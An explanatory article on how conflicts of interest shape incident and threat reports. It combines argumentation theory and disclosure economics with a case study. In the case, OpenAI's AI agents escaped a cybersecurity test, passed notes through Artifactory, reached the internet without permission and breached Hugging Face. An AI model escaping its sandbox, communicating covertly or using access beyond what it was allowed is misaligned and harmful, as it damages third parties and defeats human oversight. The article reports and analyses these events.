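# Conflicts of interest in threat and incident reports

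## Reporters with something to lose or gain

In July 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out a task by taking many actions with tools, such as running code) escaped from a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that they were its own. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, making the company a main source on the failure of its own safeguards.

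A conflict of interest exists when the party describing an event or a danger stands to gain or lose from what others conclude. Hospitals report their own surgical errors, drug companies report trials of their own drugs, and security firms report the threats that their products stop. Some of these are incident reports, which are accounts of something that has happened, and others are threat reports, which are claims that something harmful is possible, likely or under way. Readers can seldom ignore such reports, because the party with the most to lose often holds the logs, employs the witnesses and knows how the system works. They have to decide how far to rely on the reports and whom to trust to check them.

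### Involvement and stake

In this section, a reporter is "exposed" if it caused, allowed or failed to notice the event it reports, or if it could gain or lose money, standing, power or legal safety depending on what others conclude.

A reporter may have had a part in the incident, a stake in how it is reported, or both. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, mentions a specialist whom defendants regularly hire to testify in one type of civil suit. She had no part in the injury, but her reputation as a defence witness depends on how strongly she testifies. A retired engineer, on the other hand, might tell a historian about the valve he left open forty years ago. He caused the accident, but no court or employer can do much to him now. He may still care about his good name, so it is rare for someone in his position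 to have no stake at all. OpenAI had both a part and a stake, since it ran the agents and makes its money from AI models.

Victims can also have something to lose when their own weaknesses contributed to an attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline.

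Reporters usually gain knowledge from being involved in what they report, but not from merely having a stake in it. Readers who ignore the hired specialist can consult another one, but they may never learn about the valve if they ignore the engineer.

### Where a report can bend

A report results from a series of decisions, and a party with something to lose or gain can skew it at any of them. OpenAI's own chronology is detailed enough to serve as an example.

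Someone has to look for an event before it can be reported, so an organisation that spends little on monitoring, or monitors other things, will have little to report even if it is honest. OpenAI says it detected the suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the agents' last recorded work inside Hugging Face's systems. An internal team had seen earlier signs around May 26, when agents were passing notes to one another through Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages, and some were reaching the internet without permission.

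Someone then has to classify what monitoring finds. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced this to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Whether to halt a test is a separate decision from whether to tell outsiders, but an event that staff classify as normal test behaviour is unlikely to reach the people who decide on disclosure. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the staff on call were protecting the company, and they may simply have been wrong. But stopping a run causes delay, and the wish to avoid delay can bias a judgement without anyone noticing.

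A company decides whom to tell about an incident as well as whether to disclose it. OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about a vulnerability on July 6. It told Hugging Face about the agents on July 20 and the public a day later. By then, Hugging Face had published its own disclosure and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Staying silent was therefore riskier for OpenAI than if nobody outside the company had known anything.

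Even when every date in a report is correct, a company can make its disclosure look prompt, and a critic can make it look slow, by choosing which event to count from. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after its own detection, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, and about eight weeks after an internal team saw in May that agents were on the internet without permission.

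A reporter's interests can also affect how it describes an incident. OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the same document as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The two versions don't differ on any fact. One heading in OpenAI's report also places the tests "in a secure environment", although the agents got out of it.

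Each party involved in the attack also had a reason to place the cause with someone else, because what gets called the cause influences who pays and who has to change. The agents used computing sandboxes from Modal, a cloud company. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone run code, and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform (reproduced in Willison, 2026). That may well be true, but the open endpoint was only one of many contributing conditions. Others included OpenAI's choice to test with some safeguards off, an unknown flaw in Artifactory, credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's pipeline.

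### Understating and overstating

Reporters with a stake in a threat or incident may play it down to avoid blame, but they also sometimes exaggerate it. Goldman notes that a research community may habitually exaggerate how much its evidence proves, especially to outsiders, because it competes with neighbouring fields for funds and recognition. A security vendor gains customers from an alarming threat, and a campaign group or a government agency can gain influence.

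A reporter can have reasons to both understate and overstate in the same report. OpenAI had reason to play down its lapses. But it also described one of the models behind the attack as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, and the news that an unreleased model had found unknown security flaws makes the product look good even as it embarrasses OpenAI about its controls. So readers can't discount everything an interested reporter writes by the same amount. They have to judge whether the reporter had more reason to understate or overstate each claim. Sometimes this is unclear, and then knowing about the interest is less helpful.

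Reporters' interests can distort their reports without anyone lying. Goldman argues that interests can make opinions less accurate "even if sincere", and he cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (1999) of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures don't show what caused the gap, but three possible causes require no false data. Companies may have paid mainly for trials of drugs that already looked promising, which need not be a bias at all. They may have left disappointing results unpublished, which is a bias in disclosing, or worded mixed results kindly, which is a bias in describing.

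### Why an interest refutes nothing

Logic textbooks usually call the step from "she has an interest in saying so" to "so it is false" a circumstantial ad hominem, an argument against the person that appeals to the person's circumstances. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, however, keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency, as when a child tells a parent who warns against smoking that the parent smokes too. They call the appeal to interest the "bias type".

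Krabbe and Walton give an example in which Bob and Wilma discuss acid rain. Wilma argues that reports of the problem are greatly exaggerated and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think this is a good contribution, particularly if Wilma hadn't disclosed her board seat, but that listeners easily give it too much weight.

Suppose Wilma had taken the other side and called acid rain a serious problem. Bob could then have called her a hypocrite, since her company contributes to it. If either charge were enough to dismiss what she says, nobody in the coal business could be believed about acid rain. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. An AI developer is in much the same position. Critics can say it is protecting its sales if it calls its systems safe, and if it calls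 them dangerous, they will ask why it builds them or suspect it of advertising.

Krabbe and Walton propose treating a charge of bias as shifting the burden of proof to the accused, who can then answer it. Wilma might concede that her view is what one would expect from a coal director, then point to an independent agency's investigation that reached the same conclusion. Bob would then have to look at the investigation.

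*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) provides questions for testing such attacks. Walton wrote them for the inconsistency type, but two of them work as well for interest. Does the argument depend on the speaker's credibility? Is the critic concluding only that the speaker's credibility is open to question, or that the claim is false? If the smoking parent shows the child evidence of diseased lungs, the argument still stands even though the parent smokes, but if the parent only says "trust me", the smoking undermines it.

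Hitchcock, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, goes further and denies that the fallacy exists. He accepts that an affiliation can put a reader on guard and that treating it as proof of falsehood would be a mistake, but he thinks real people hardly ever make that mistake. He once asked a speaker on climate change about a slide saying that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions, and the speaker agreed that he wanted the audience to scrutinise those critics more carefully. A few letters to the editor and one exchange of e-mails are thin support for such a broad claim. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, also gives some reason to doubt it. She argues that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. The dispute changes little for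 a reader of incident reports, since both sides agree that an interest lowers the weight of a person's word and leaves the truth of the claim open.

The strength of a report as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if its content is true than if it is false. If a company would announce "no customer data was affected" whatever had happened, the ratio is 1, and the announcement gives the reader no reason to change their mind about the claim. The announcement would count against the claim only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the company was more likely to make the claim when it was false than when it was true. A conflict of interest alone rarely pushes the ratio that low.

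### How much rests on the reporter's word

Futility Closet's *Making Cases* (2018) quotes Samuel Johnson's paraphrase of a comparison by Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist. Testimony is like an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, while argument is like an arrow from a crossbow, which flies as hard when a child shoots it. By this comparison, a reporter's interest in the outcome weakens their testimony but not their arguments.

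Most incident reports contain both claims that others can check and claims that rest on the reporter's word. OpenAI's statement that its agents acted without malicious intent was convenient for OpenAI, but it had outside support. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of the employees who worked on its postmortem concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face was the injured party and had no obvious reason to be kind. The logs record actions, however, so the absence of malice is still an interpretation. OpenAI holds the records of what the staff on call knew and considered on June 27, so its conflict of interest bears fully on its account of that. Still, the June 27 episode makes OpenAI look bad, and a party seldom invents facts that harm it.

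Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He notes that interests are often among the easiest to discover. A layperson is justified in trusting an expert with no detectable bias over one with a clear bias if there is no other evidence to go on. These conditions are narrow, since both sides often have interests. A whole field may even share an interest, which makes agreement within the field weaker evidence than it appears.

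He works out when agreement adds anything. Let X assert a claim H, and let Y agree. The second voice multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time regardless of the truth. Goldman makes this point about beliefs, and it also applies to reports. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If a consultant would confirm a true account nine times in ten and a false one three times in ten, the consultant's agreement triples the ratio. If the consultant saw only what the company chose to show, or fears losing the next contract, the factor moves back towards 1. Hugging Face's logs added a good deal of evidence because they were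 a separate record of the same events.

### Witnesses and judges

English common law once barred interested witnesses from testifying, for fear of perjury. Parliament ended this for most of them with the Evidence Act, 1843. It explained in the preamble that the exclusions often obstructed the inquiry after truth, and that those who decide a case should have full information and judge for themselves how far to believe each witness. For defendants in the courts of equity, the Act stated explicitly that their interest was to count only as "affecting or tending to affect the credit" of the witness, according to the text reproduced by the legal database PacLII.

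Parties to a lawsuit remained barred from testifying for eight more years. In the Lords debate of April 1851, recorded in Hansard, a speaker argued that they had only ever been excluded because of their interest in the outcome, and that Parliament had no grounds for keeping the rule for them after dropping it for everyone else. The Spectator made a stronger argument on May 3, that criminal courts seek out the victim's testimony even though the victim is the witness most likely to colour the story. The Evidence Act, 1851, then made parties "competent and compellable", meaning that they could testify and that a court could make them do so.

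In the United States, Rule 601 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also dropped interest as a ground for disqualifying a witness, according to the advisory committee's notes, which Justia reprints. The notes describe one exception that survives in state law, the Dead Man's Acts, which in various forms stop interested people from testifying about their dealings with someone who has died. The committee doubted that these statutes were wise, even though the one person who could have contradicted the witness is dead.

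The law now lets interested witnesses testify, but it still disqualifies interested judges, in keeping with the maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* notes that judges must step aside from cases in which their personal interests could influence the decision. The difference has a practical basis. A court that excludes an interested witness loses whatever only that witness knows, while a court that replaces an interested judge usually loses little, because another judge can hear the same evidence. A court can also discount a biased witness's testimony, but if the judge is biased, that discounting becomes unreliable.

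A company that investigates itself is both witness and judge, often within a page. OpenAI is a witness when it gives the date of an alert, and excluding its account would only leave everyone else less informed. But it is judging its own work when it concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The maxim that no one should judge their own case, which some legal scholars criticize, is a reason not to leave that judgment to OpenAI alone.

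## What formal models let a reader infer

Bayes' rule is the formula for how far evidence should move a belief. A reader multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio of the evidence to get the updated odds. When the evidence is a report, a conflict of interest can change that ratio.

### Denials and warnings

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company had a serious incident last month. The company denies it. Companies in its position would deny 70% of real incidents and would always deny an incident that never happened, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7. The odds fall to 0.7 to 4, a probability of about 15%, so the reader should be almost as worried as before the denial. Now suppose a neutral monitor with access to the same systems reports nothing wrong, and that it misses 10% of real incidents. The ratio for its report is 0.1,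 and the probability falls to about 2%.

A party that gains from alarm errs in a different way, by giving too many false warnings. Suppose again that 20% of possible threats are real, and that a security vendor would warn of 90% of the real ones and 40% of the unreal ones. Out of 1,000 possible threats, the vendor warns of 180 of the 200 real ones and 320 of the 800 unreal ones. Only 180 of its 500 warnings are right, so a warning raises the probability that a threat is real from 20% to 36%. If the vendor warned of only 5% of unreal threats, 180 of its 220 warnings would be right, and a warning would raise the probability to 82%. The vendor catches the same share of real threats in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from false warnings. These are hard to count because a threat that comes to nothing may have been unreal, or somebody may have averted it.

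The alarmist vendor's silence is more useful than its warnings. It doesn't warn about 500 of the 1,000 possible threats, and only 20 of those are real, so its silence lowers the probability that a possible threat is real to 4%.

Readers seldom know these rates, but a wrong guess matters much less for a denial than for a warning. If the company would deny anywhere from 50% to 95% of real incidents, the probability of an incident after a denial is between 11% and 19%, and most readers would act the same way across that range. For a warning, false-alarm rates of 5% and 40% gave probabilities of 82% and 36%.

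### Admissions

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the party making it. Readers usually give such statements extra weight, and the likelihood ratio explains why. If a company admits 30% of real incidents and denies the other 70%, and misreading its own logs leads it to admit a serious incident 1% of the time when there was none, the ratio is 30. An admission then raises the probability that an incident occurred from 20% to 88%. A report from a neutral monitor that caught 90% of real incidents and raised false alarms 5% of the time would raise it only to 82%. The company is a bad source for finding out whether incidents happen, because it hides most of them, but a reader can be fairly sure of one it admits. This is mainly because the company has almost no reason to admit to something that didn't happen, rather than because it is generally honest.

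An admission loses its extra weight when the reporter has a reason to make it even if it is false. For example, an AI developer may say that its unreleased model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers, which sounds like a confession but also advertises the model. If the developer would make the claim in 30% of the cases where it is true and 15% of those where it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and a reader who started at a probability of 20% should move to 33%. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack contained both kinds of statement, so a reader should assign a high ratio to the admission that staff missed early signs and a much lower one to the remark about how capable the model was.

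A company may admit to a minor lapse to hide a major one. Suppose a reader sees a 15% chance that a company had only a minor lapse and a 5% chance that it had a major one. The company would admit to a minor lapse 30% of the time if that was all that happened. It would make the same admission 60% of the time after a major lapse, because a modest confession may stop people from looking further. It never confesses when nothing happened. After the admission, the chance of a major lapse is 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3), or 40%, which is eight times the reader's original estimate.

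A company sometimes makes an admission that is true and damaging to itself when the facts are about to emerge anyway. Such an admission adds little to what the reader would soon have known, and it is poor evidence that the company is candid about matters nobody else can see.

### Silence from a reporter known to hold the evidence

So far we have treated the reporter's habits as fixed numbers. Game theorists instead derive them by treating reporter and reader as players who each anticipate what the other will do. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. Both concluded that the seller discloses everything, even if the product is bad and the seller might be expected to keep quiet and pass for average.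 Economists call this result unravelling.

Grossman's example is a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print any true statement on the label. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

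In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, Smith goes through the reasoning in rounds. Students' grade averages are equally likely to fall anywhere from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose at first that only students with 3.8 or more show their grades. An employer will then assume that a silent student has a 2.9, the midpoint between 2.0 and 3.8. Every student above 2.9 does better by showing their grades, and once they do, the average of those who stay silent falls to 2.45. Everyone above 2.45 then has reason to show their grades too, and so on, until silence implies a 2.0.

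Milgrom's proof needs no rounds. The seller always has the option of showing all the data, so any other report it chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases unless they are too low in others. They are never too low, so they are never too high either, and the seller has concealed nothing that matters to the buyer. (There is another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the seller therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside because a buyer who received precise evidence would hardly ignore it.)

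Applied to incidents, the argument implies that if everyone knows a company has a complete log of an attack and could release it for free, a refusal to comment means that the log shows the worst. Likewise, if a vendor that gains from alarm says a threat is grave but won't show evidence that it could easily show, readers should assume the evidence is weak. Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose, as well as forbidding them to lie. His result implies that it needn't under his assumptions, because buyers' suspicion already pushes sellers to disclose.

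That world differs from most incidents in several ways. It requires a reader who knows which way the reporter wants to push them and is suspicious enough to assume the worst when the reporter is silent. (Laboratory experiments can test whether real people are that suspicious.) It also requires the reporter's statements to be checkable. Milgrom adds that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which hardly any reader of an incident report can do.

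Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller then shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown. AI developers make a similar selection when they publish a few transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions during one run) out of thousands. If a company has twenty test scores that fell at random between 0 and 1 and publishes the best three, those three will average about 0.9, although the typical score is 0.5. A reader who knows that there were twenty scores can correct for this. Milgrom suggested studying the case in which the reader doesn't know how many there were, but left it for others.

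Smith presents a model by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia in which the firm also pays a fixed cost c whenever it discloses. The firm then stays silent about results below some threshold T, where T − c equals the average of all results below T. If results are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c, and with a cost of 0.1 the firm withholds every result below 0.2. In computer security, disclosure often does harm, because details of an unrepaired flaw help other attackers. But a company with something to hide can give the same reason for staying silent, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is the real one.

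### Silence from a reporter who may know nothing

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that wouldn't hurt the firm's future earnings if released. In his model, which Smith sets out in full, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors can't tell him from one who has nothing to disclose.

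To see how much a reporter can hide, let the quality of a company's safety record be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the company holds evidence of its own record. Let t be the quality that readers assume when the company says nothing. The company will publish any result above t and withhold any result below it. Silence can then come about in two ways. With probability 1 − p the company has no evidence, and its record is ½ on average. With probability pt it has evidence of a record below t, and that record is t/2 on average. Readers who understand this will set t to the weighted average:

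t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p.

The company withholds every result below 0.41 when p is 0.5, below 0.24 when p is 0.9, and below 0.09 when p is 0.99. Full unravelling occurs only when readers are certain the company has the evidence.

The same formula can be used to calculate how often a silent company is hiding something. The total probability of silence is √(1 − p). When p is 0.5, the company is silent 71% of the time and is hiding something in 29% of those cases. When p is 0.9, it is silent only 32% of the time but is hiding something in 68% of those cases. "We have nothing to report" should therefore worry a reader more when it comes from a company with excellent monitoring.

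This is an argument for duties to monitor systems and keep logs, since both raise p, but the duties would have to be demanding to expose the worst records. The probability that the company has evidence and withholds it is pt, which is 21% when p is 0.5 and 22% when p is 0.9, with a peak of 25% in between. Better monitoring therefore gives the company more to publish and, up to a point, more to withhold. The company always withholds the worst records. It withholds a record of 0.1 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, and publishes it only when p reaches about 0.99. Moderate monitoring duties would thus give readers more reason to distrust silence, but would not bring out the most serious incidents.

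The value of t depends on what readers believe p to be, so good monitoring doesn't make a company more open if nobody outside knows about it. An outside check that the logs exist and are complete would help, even if the checker published none of their contents.

Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug trials better than earnings, because outsiders don't know when a firm gets trial results, while it is hard to see how a firm could know nothing useful about its own earnings. Incidents are more like drug trials. A regulator could make them more like earnings by requiring a company to make a statement every quarter, even if only to say that it looked and found nothing. The company would then break a rule by staying silent, and to hide an incident it would have to make a false statement, which is usually easier to punish than an omission.

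Dye's model overstates companies' incentive to look for evidence. In the model, a company can only gain from having evidence, because it can publish good results and bury bad ones at no risk. In practice, buried evidence may turn up in a lawsuit or a leak and prove that the company knew. A company that fears this may prefer not to look. So requiring companies to report whatever they find, without requiring them to monitor, could reduce monitoring.

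Logs also show when a company learned something. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, points to a pattern that can reveal withholding. Managers release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, but only after investors have learned bad news on their own. The managers apparently had that information and withheld it because it was still worse than what investors had assumed before the news. A company may also have gathered the evidence in a hurry after the news broke, which would look the same from outside, but dated logs can settle which happened.

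In both Verrecchia's model and Dye's, firms withhold their worst news. Smith notes that managers nevertheless often disclose bad news, and he cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that voluntary disclosure models can't explain how often they do. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they wait. Either motive makes a voluntary admission somewhat less surprising, and a company can later use a reputation for candour when it wants readers to believe a convenient claim.

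### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman mentions a doctor who could easily prove how many malpractice suits he faces, but who can't prove that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Many of the most important statements in incident and threat reports can't be proved either, such as what an AI agent intended or how likely a similar attack is next year. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory by whether claims can be proved. In one class of models the reporter can withhold information but not lie, as in Grossman and Milgrom, and in the other the reporter can say anything, which economists call cheap talk.

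*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. In the model, a biased reporter can convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The number of ranges depends on how much the reporter's and the reader's preferences differ.

Suppose the danger from a new technology is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the reporter knows the level. The reader wants a response equal to the danger, while the reporter always wants one 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they want. If the reader took exact figures at face value, a reporter who saw 0.5 would say 0.6. The reader would learn to subtract 0.1, the reporter would add more to make up for it, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

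A cruder code can survive. Suppose the reporter says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at a. The reader responds to "low" with a/2 and to "high" with (1 + a)/2, the midpoints of the two ranges. The reporter will use the words honestly only if, with the danger exactly at the boundary, it doesn't care which response it gets. At that point it wants a + 0.1, which must lie halfway between the two responses:

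(a + 0.1) − a/2 = (1 + a)/2 − (a + 0.1)

This gives a cutoff of a = 0.3. The reader responds with 0.15 to a report that the danger is below the cutoff and 0.65 to a report that it is above. A reporter who sees a danger of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The reporter knows the danger exactly but can convey only whether it is above or below 0.3. Conveying which of three ranges it falls in would require a bias under 1/12, and with a bias of 1/4 or more the reporter can convey nothing.

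A report of "low" places the danger in the bottom three-tenths of the scale, while "high" leaves the other seven-tenths open, so a reporter that leans towards alarm conveys more when it reassures. For a company that wants the response to be 0.1 too weak, the boundary moves to 0.7, and the reader can place an incident the company calls severe in the top three-tenths. Admissions against interest are more informative here too, and this result doesn't depend on an assumption about how often the company makes them.

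The weakest assumption is that the reader knows the size of the bias. A reader who can't tell whether a vendor's bias is 0.05 or 0.3 doesn't know whether its "high" means anything. The model also assumes that lying carries no penalty and that the two parties meet only once. A vendor that deals with the same customers every year has more to lose from a false alarm, and can perhaps be more precise. Making the claim checkable also helps. When a company says an attack did little damage, that is cheap talk until somebody else can read the logs. After that, the models of withholding are the better guide.

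### Rival reporters

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines whether hearing from rival interested parties helps a reader get the truth when the information is verifiable. A sophisticated reader who knows what the relevant facts are and what each party wants can get the truth from a single party by being sceptical. If the reader lacks that knowledge or sophistication, rivalry doesn't in general guarantee that all the facts come out. It can do so if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because then someone gains from revealing each fact.

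*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes the unsophisticated reader of this model as someone who learns only what others tell them and infers nothing from what is left out. Such a reader might be following a dispute in which a developer's AI agents have damaged a customer's systems, and the logs show that the developer ignored an alarm and the customer had left a password exposed. Each side will mention the other's mistake, so even this reader learns both facts.

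But the customer can only mention the alarm if it has the logs. If only the developer has them, the reader will learn about the password and nothing else. In the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face had its own logs, so it could give a competing account of what the agents did in its systems. No other party could do that for what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

Rivals may also share an interest. A developer and a cloud provider may argue about whose settings let an agent escape, while neither wants to publish evidence that such escapes are common. The result also depends on parties being unable to falsify evidence. If they can falsify it, even with difficulty, a reader may remain uncertain even when two opposed parties both know the truth.

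### Paying someone to look

Milgrom and Roberts start with parties who already have the evidence. Often someone must first find it, and Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that this can be a reason to hire two partisan investigators instead of one neutral one. In their model, as Beniers and colleagues restate it, a decision maker can move in one direction, move in the opposite direction or leave things as they are, and there may be evidence for either move. Investigators' effort and the quality of their evidence are hard to write into a contract, so their pay can depend only on the decision. Evidence for one move cancels evidence for the other, so a single investigator who works hard and finds both leaves the decision unchanged and is paid the same as one who did nothing.

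Suppose a regulator may tighten or relax the rules for a company after an incident, and an investigator gets a bonus if the rules change. Searching for evidence for either change costs her $10,000 of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. If she searches one side only, she has a 30% chance of the bonus. If she searches both, she gets it only when she finds evidence on one side and none on the other, which happens 42% of the time. The second search adds 12 percentage points, so she will do it only if the bonus is at least $83,000. At that bonus, the regulator pays an average of $35,000 for $20,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second search would not raise her chances, and no bonus would get her to search both sides.

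If the regulator hires two advocates and pays each only when the decision goes that advocate's way, each has a 21% chance of winning, which is the chance of finding evidence while the opponent finds none. A bonus of about $48,000 is enough to get each advocate to search, and the regulator pays $20,000 on average for the same two searches.

In the model of Beniers and colleagues, when both advocates search over a long period and one finds something early, the other can at best bring the decision back to where it started. She will keep searching only if she is paid for that outcome, but then she may also be paid without searching. Letting one advocate search first and the other respond avoids some of this expense, though the process takes longer or each side gets less time to search. A company's own incident report followed by a funded critic's reply would have roughly this form.

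The case for advocates depends on both sides having similar chances of finding the evidence they look for, which is rarely true after an incident inside a company's own systems. If the injured party's advocate can't see the logs, she has almost no chance of finding anything, and paying her more won't change that. The case against a single neutral investigator also depends on the investigator's pay being tied to the decision. An accident investigator who earns a public salary and whose career doesn't depend on the verdict lacks that reason to neglect one side, but she also has no bonus to motivate her to work hard.

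### When a violator reports itself

A company that has broken a rule must decide whether to make a self-report, meaning a report by the party whose own conduct is in question. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this choice in 1994, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Let r be the penalty for a violator that reports itself, F the full penalty for one that the authorities catch, and q the probability that they catch it if it keeps quiet. The violator reports if

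r < q × F.

If a company has a 20% chance of being caught and the full penalty is $10 million, it will report itself if doing so costs less than $2 million. A reduced penalty of $1.9 million needn't encourage violations, because a company thinking of breaking the rule still expects to pay almost as much as it would without the scheme. The authority also saves the expense of finding the violators that come forward.

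The condition assumes that the penalty is the company's only possible loss. Suppose that a public report would also cost it $5 million in lost customers, and that exposure by others would cost it $8 million on top of the $10 million penalty. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of keeping quiet is 20% of $18 million, or $3.6 million. That is less than the $5 million cost of reporting, so the company won't report even if the authority waives the penalty. Protected reporting schemes can reduce both the penalty and the loss of customers by shielding those who report from some penalties or from being named. Raising the chance of detection increases the expected cost of silence. At 30%, that cost is $5.4 million, so a company that faces no penalty for reporting will report.

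The violator must also be able to pay the full penalty. If a small company would go bankrupt at $3 million, a $10 million fine deters it no more than a $3 million one, and with a 20% chance of detection it will report only if reporting costs it less than $600,000. A discount for self-reporting also can't influence a company that doesn't know it has broken a rule, so it needs to be combined with a duty to monitor.

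The chance of detection can change suddenly, as it did for OpenAI once Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Honest and purely calculating companies will both report at that point, so the decision to report does little to distinguish them. When a company reports an incident that nobody else could have found, that is much better evidence of how it treats its other incidents.

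## Experiments on biased judgment, disclosed interests and paid auditors

Most formal models of reporting assume that the reporter knows the truth and decides how much of it to tell, and that readers correct sensibly for what the reporter may be hiding. In experiments, however, people who have taken a side often misread the evidence without meaning to, and readers tend to correct too little even for a bias they know about. Researchers in India have tested a remedy by changing who chooses, pays and checks pollution auditors.

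### Sincere bias

A company that calls an incident minor may be lying, or it may have persuaded itself that the incident was minor. A large enough fine for lying would make a liar give the answer they know is right, but it won't change what people say if they already believe their answer.

Experimenters can distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere bias by paying people for accuracy. For example, one group has to argue that a firm is worth a lot, and another that it is worth little. Both then give private estimates that their own side will never see, with a bonus for coming close to the right figure. Anyone who was exaggerating on purpose should now stop, because exaggeration can only cost them money. If the two groups' private estimates still differ, at least some people probably believe their own side's case.

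*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Participants read the case file, took the part of the plaintiff or the defendant, and predicted what a judge who had read the same file would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two sides then tried to negotiate a settlement. Those playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant.

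In an earlier version of the experiment, pairs whose predictions were further apart were also less likely to settle. This was only a correlation, since stubborn people might both predict extreme awards and refuse to compromise. So in 1995 the researchers told some participants which side they were on before they read the file, and told others afterwards. Everyone read the same pages and had the same reasons to bargain hard, but those who learned their side afterwards made closer predictions and settled more often. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) take this as evidence that the bias itself causes negotiations to fail.

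The effect of timing suggests that much of the bias arises while people are reading the evidence. An engineer who reads the logs knowing that her own team is under suspicion may notice different entries from a stranger, and asking her afterwards to be fair won't recover the ones she missed. Babcock and colleagues found that having participants list the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining helped. But these findings all come from people playing roles for small sums. Someone whose job is at risk has a stronger motive to see the evidence one way, but may also have more training in reading it.

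In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five problems that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

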